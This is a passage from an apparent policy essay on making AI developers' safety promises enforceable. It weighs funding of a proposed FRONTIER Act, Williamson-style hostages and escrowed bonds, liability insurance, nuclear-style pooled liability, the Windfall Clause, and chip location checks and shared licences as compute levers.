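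A law can also remain in force while its enforcer runs short of money. The US tax authority audited 0.9% of individual tax returns for 2010 and only 0.25% for 2019, after years of cuts to its budget and staff. The FRONTIER Act could have the same problem. It would charge developers fees to pay for the register of companies, but the fees wouldn't cover the more expensive work of licensing assessors and reviewing their reports. Congress would have to fund that work separately, so a hostile majority could withhold the money without repealing the Act.

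Industry influence could also weaken the bill through its thresholds. The Commerce Department could raise, but never lower, the amount of computing power or spending that brings a developer under the law. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so some dangerous models may eventually fall below the thresholds. An official friendly to the industry could speed this up by raising them. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary in charge, who would have no fixed term to protect them from political pressure.

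A law is harder to leave unenforced when several officials can enforce it. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could receive companies' reports and sue over most violations, even if the federal government did nothing. But the bill puts a state's case on hold if the US attorney general sues over the same violation, and a binding resolution of the federal case could prevent the state's case from resuming. A president who wanted to protect a company might therefore achieve more by having the federal government sue it and settle cheaply than by having it not sue at all.

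## Would money at stake or control of chips make promises harder to break?

A fine works only if an official is willing to pursue it, and even the largest fines are small compared with an AI company's revenue. A company could instead hand over something valuable in advance and agree to forfeit it for breaking a promise.

The economist Oliver Williamson called such a pledge a hostage, after the relatives that rulers once handed over to guarantee a treaty. His 1983 paper *Credible Commitments* applies the idea to business contracts. His 1985 book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* works through a model in which the party that gives the hostage also gains from it.

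Suppose a supplier must spend 16 on special equipment before it can fill an order, and another 20 to make the goods. The buyer learns only later what the goods are worth to it, with any value from 0 to 100 equally likely, and can then cancel the order.

| | No hostage | Buyer forfeits 16 to the supplier if it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Price at which the supplier breaks even | 60 | 36 |
| Chance that the buyer takes the goods | 40% | 80% |
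| Buyer's expected gain | 8 | 16 |

Without a hostage, the supplier charges 60 because it has to recover the cost of its equipment from the few orders that go ahead. With a hostage, it can charge much less because it no longer loses money when the buyer cancels. The buyer's expected gain doubles, even though the buyer sometimes forfeits the 16.

### When a hostage works

A hostage secures a promise only if losing it would hurt the giver. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how King Stephen of England took John Marshal's son William as a guarantee that John would keep an agreement. John used the time to prepare for a siege. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could father more sons. Stephen couldn't bring himself to carry out the threat.

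The holder must not gain by seizing the hostage unfairly. In the example, a supplier that wanted the 16 might provoke the buyer into cancelling. Williamson suggested that a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the ugly one, because the other side will be less tempted to keep her. Parisi (2017) uses this difference in value to distinguish a hostage from ordinary collateral, which both parties usually value equally. But a hostage worthless to the supplier can't compensate the supplier for wasted equipment, so the supplier would charge more.

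Someone also has to notice the breach. In the earlier pause example, a company gained 100 by breaking its promise. The promise is credible only if the stake multiplied by the chance of detection is at least 100:

| Chance that outsiders detect a breach | Smallest stake that deters it |
|---|---|
| 25% | 400 |
| 50% | 200 |
| 80% | 125 |
| 100% | 100 |

Better detection can therefore replace a larger stake. A company that can put up only 150 can still make a believable promise if outsiders would catch at least two-thirds of breaches.

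Mistaken accusations make the stake less effective. Suppose inspectors catch half of all breaches but also wrongly accuse 10% of companies that did pause. Breaking the promise then raises a company's chance of losing its stake only from 10% to 50%, so the stake has to be 250. A company that paused would still lose 25 on average, which might put it off promising at all.

### A bond held by a third party

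An AI company could place money with a bank or trust and forfeit it if an independent evaluator found that the company had broken a promise. None of the leading developers appears to have done this.

The sums would be affordable. On the rough guess in the previous section, a three-month delay to a new model would cost Anthropic $1.7 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the bond would have to be $3.4 billion, or about 1.4% of the money the company had after its share sale. If Anthropic could earn five percentage points more by investing the $3.4 billion elsewhere, the bond would cost it $170 million a year. Raising the chance of detection to 80% would cut the bond to $2.1 billion and save about $64 million a year, which could pay for many evaluators.

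The bond would have to grow with the company. If Anthropic's revenue tripled, a delay would cost $5.1 billion and the bond would have to rise to $10.2 billion. The contract could require the company to add money every quarter and treat a refusal as a breach. It could also hold the money for two years after a company leaves, so that no company can take its money out just before a difficult decision.

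Whoever receives a forfeited bond should have no say in whether the company broke its promise. A government that kept the money would have a reason to invent a breach. Spreading the money among many recipients, as Schelling suggested for his bet, would reduce that temptation.

Williamson thought that money bonds also fail because contracts are incomplete. The parties can't foresee every situation, so they haggle later over what the contract requires. This would be a serious problem for a promise about dangerous AI, since Anthropic has struggled even to define which models its remaining promises cover. A bond would work better for a narrow promise, such as giving evaluators access within 48 hours, than for a general promise to be safe.

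### Liability and compulsory insurance

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A law could also require it to carry insurance, so that victims can collect. The United States has no such federal scheme for AI. Lau and colleagues list AI liability rules among the demands in a November 2026 roadmap by Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders.

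An insurer with its own money at risk has a reason to inspect its customers. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and a careless one has a 3% chance. Premiums that just cover the expected damage would be $100 million and $300 million, so being careful would save $200 million a year. But if the insurer can't tell which developer is careful, it will charge both the same, and neither will save anything on premiums by being careful. So the insurer would need access much like an embedded evaluator's.

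Liability also punishes harm, not broken promises. A company that secretly ignores its own danger threshold and gets lucky pays nothing.

A bigger problem is that a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and could remove that risk by spending $500 million. Society would benefit, because the spending avoids an expected $1 billion of harm. But bankruptcy limits the company's loss to $100 billion, so the spending would save the company only $100 million on average, and it will prefer to take the risk.

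Insurance for the full $1 trillion would correct this, since the premium would reflect all the harm, but the insurer probably couldn't pay such a large claim. Courts could instead award extra damages for smaller accidents that might have been far worse. If one in 1,000 such accidents would lead to the $900 billion of harm that the company can't pay for, each accident should cost the company an extra $900 million. Judges may be reluctant to charge a company that much for a disaster that didn't happen.

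### How the nuclear industry pools its liability

Owners of American nuclear power plants share the cost of a large accident under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the amounts as of 2025:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happens | $500 million |
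| Payments after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion in total |
| Surcharge of up to 5% | The same owners | About $7.9 million per reactor, or $750 million in total |

The three layers come to just over $16 billion. If an accident used up the pool, Congress would have to consider further relief. The worst American accident so far, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to about $71 million in claims and legal costs, which the first layer covered.

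Unlike a bond, the second layer ties up no money in advance. It also gives every owner a reason to care about safety at other plants, because each would have to help pay for someone else's accident. AI developers could watch one another in a similar way, and they understand the technology better than most insurers do.

But there are far fewer AI developers than reactors. Five developers could probably afford to promise the roughly $3.3 billion each needed to match the nuclear pool, but covering $1 trillion of harm would take $200 billion each. A disaster that destroyed confidence in AI might also leave all five short of money when their payments were due.

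In return for joining the pool, the industry got a limit on what each owner has to pay, because Congress wanted to encourage private investment in nuclear power. A similar limit might persuade AI companies to accept strict liability, but the public would bear the cost of any harm above the limit.

### The Windfall Clause

A company could also promise to give away part of its profits if it becomes extraordinarily rich. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign a contract to do this while nobody knows which of them will win. They had in mind profits of at least about 1% of the world's annual economic output.

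O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in an earlier paper on *The Windfall Clause*, suggested a schedule that works like income tax. Their example is a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when the world economy produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars):

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | 0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
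| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The company would owe $488.12 billion that year, just under 10% of its profit. Signing costs much less, because a windfall is unlikely and far away. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million, assuming a 1% chance that the company owes that sum every year from 2060. Discounting the payments back to 2019 at their rate of 10% a year gives closer to $1 billion. Either figure is a tiny fraction of the eventual bill, so a company that was happy to sign could later have a very strong reason to escape the commitment.

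In 2020, before he co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, Jan Leike objected that a very profitable company could outspend the people who drafted the contract binding it. In *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, he imagined a company with annual profits of $11 trillion, which could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to get out of the contract for one year. If the drafters had spent $10 million on making the contract watertight, the company could outspend them by a million to one. Leike compared this with the "McLibel" case, in which McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two activists who spent about £30,000, a ratio of less than 1,000 to one.

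One reply is that extra spending on lawyers eventually stops helping, because the result depends on the evidence and the judge. The contract could also name a single recipient, who would have a lot to gain from enforcing it, and require the company to pay that recipient's legal fees.

*The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem* argues that an English court might also award very little for a broken promise, because damages normally cover what the other party lost and a judge might dismiss a future windfall as speculation. Before the profits arrive, the company could also sell its technology to a buyer that never signed the contract. The contract could have a panel of experts settle disputes over damages, or it could promise a special class of shares instead of cash, since English courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique.

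Giving the shares to an outsider in advance would be safer still, because to break its promise the company would then have to take them back instead of just refusing to pay. The OpenAI Foundation already owns about 26% of OpenAI's business, so it has a claim on future profits that doesn't depend on a later donation.

Some critics would rather tax windfall profits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but argue that a contract needs only the company's agreement and can send money to people in other countries. The profit-sharing clause would do little to slow a race, since the winner in their example keeps more than 90% of its profit. It also gives nobody the power to inspect or stop a dangerous model.

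### Using compute as a lever

A bond or an insurance policy makes it more expensive for an AI company to break a promise, while control of its compute could stop the company from carrying on. Williamson describes how a franchiser can rent shops to its franchisees on short leases, so that a franchisee who cuts corners risks losing the premises and whatever he spent on fitting them out. A developer that rents its compute is in a similar position, because the owner could cut off the compute it needs for its next model.

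Very little of this machinery exists for enforcing safety promises:

| Lever | What existed in early December 2026 | What people had only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers as gatekeepers | A US interim rule on Chinese developers' use of restricted chips in overseas data centres | A permanent ban on such remote access for the most advanced chips; a duty to cut off developers that break safety rules |
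| Reports of large training runs | Notification to the European Commission above 10²⁵ operations | A general US reporting duty |
| Location checks on chips | Nvidia's own tool, compulsory for some overseas cloud companies | The Chip Security Act |
| Licences to operate chips | None | A bill planned for 2027; licences controlled by several parties |

**Cloud providers** know who rents their chips and how many, so they could report a developer that starts a very large training run during a pause, and suspend its service if a court or regulator asked. The Commerce Department's interim rule of 16 November was meant to stop Chinese developers from renting chips they can't legally import. It doesn't make a provider responsible for an American developer's safety promises.

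Reporting would help outsiders notice a breach. President Biden's 2023 executive order led to a US requirement to report the largest training runs, but President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. According to Koonin's *Regulating AI Development* (2026), a June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme for sharing models with federal evaluators and ruled out using the scheme to require licences.

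Koonin doubts that inspectors could verify limits on training. A data centre that trains a language model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, and a developer can copy a finished model in seconds. This is a strong objection to policing small models but a weaker one to policing the leading developers, whose computing power equals that of hundreds of thousands of H100 chips or more. Inspectors know where to find data centres of that size, but would need access to records inside them to learn what the chips were doing.

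### How a location check works

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a way to check where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with proof of its identity, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Such a reply to a server in Kuala Lumpur would show that the chip was not in mainland China. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply proves less, because an honest customer may have a bad connection.

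*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software system of this kind would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* objects that location checks are untested at scale and could make chips easier to attack. Location checks also reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out, so inspectors would still need to visit some sites.

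Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia hasn't disclosed any penalty for customers that fail its checks.

The Chip Security Act would legally require location checks. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by 4 December congressional leaders and the relevant committee heads had agreed to put the Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. Even if the Act became law, officials could only locate a smuggled chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the measure, quotes a passage saying that it doesn't require a "kill switch".

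### Licences that several parties control

Representative Bill Foster plans a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips. Each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

If licences lasted only a few months, a developer would have to keep getting permission to continue, much as William III needed Parliament to renew his customs revenue. But whoever renewed the licences could demand favours in return, so the power would be safer if several parties shared it.

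Suppose five bodies each hold a key, and any three can renew a licence. Three would also have to refuse to stop a developer. If each body has an independent 10% chance of acting corruptly, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%, compared with 10% for a single keyholder. The protection disappears if one president can appoint or threaten all five, so some of the keyholders could be courts, state officials or allied governments.

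### Objections to relying on compute

Chip and cloud companies are also dominant firms, and they often have a stake in the developers they would be policing, as Anthropic's suppliers do. Nvidia's record gives further reason for doubt. In 2025 its chief executive said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, despite reports of large smuggling networks. According to Infobae, Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the Chip Security Act's requirements, while a trade association that includes Nvidia called those requirements potentially unworkable. Nvidia hasn't confirmed Foster's account.

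A legal duty with independent inspections would reduce this conflict of interest. A cloud company might welcome it, because it could then cut off a customer without having to justify the decision as its own.

Limits on compute also weaken as developers learn to achieve the same capabilities with less of it. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, and that amount falls by two-thirds each year. After two years it would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵, and a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ would miss it. Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to monitor many more companies. Licences would also have little effect on chips already in use, unless chipmakers could add the necessary controls through software.

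The last objection is that control of compute is a source of power. Export controls were enough to make Anthropic suspend Claude Fable 5. If the government could switch off chips, it could also stop a developer's internal work, and so could a hacker who stole the keys. Misusing location checks would be much less dangerous, but they can't stop a developer from breaking its promise in a permitted data centre.
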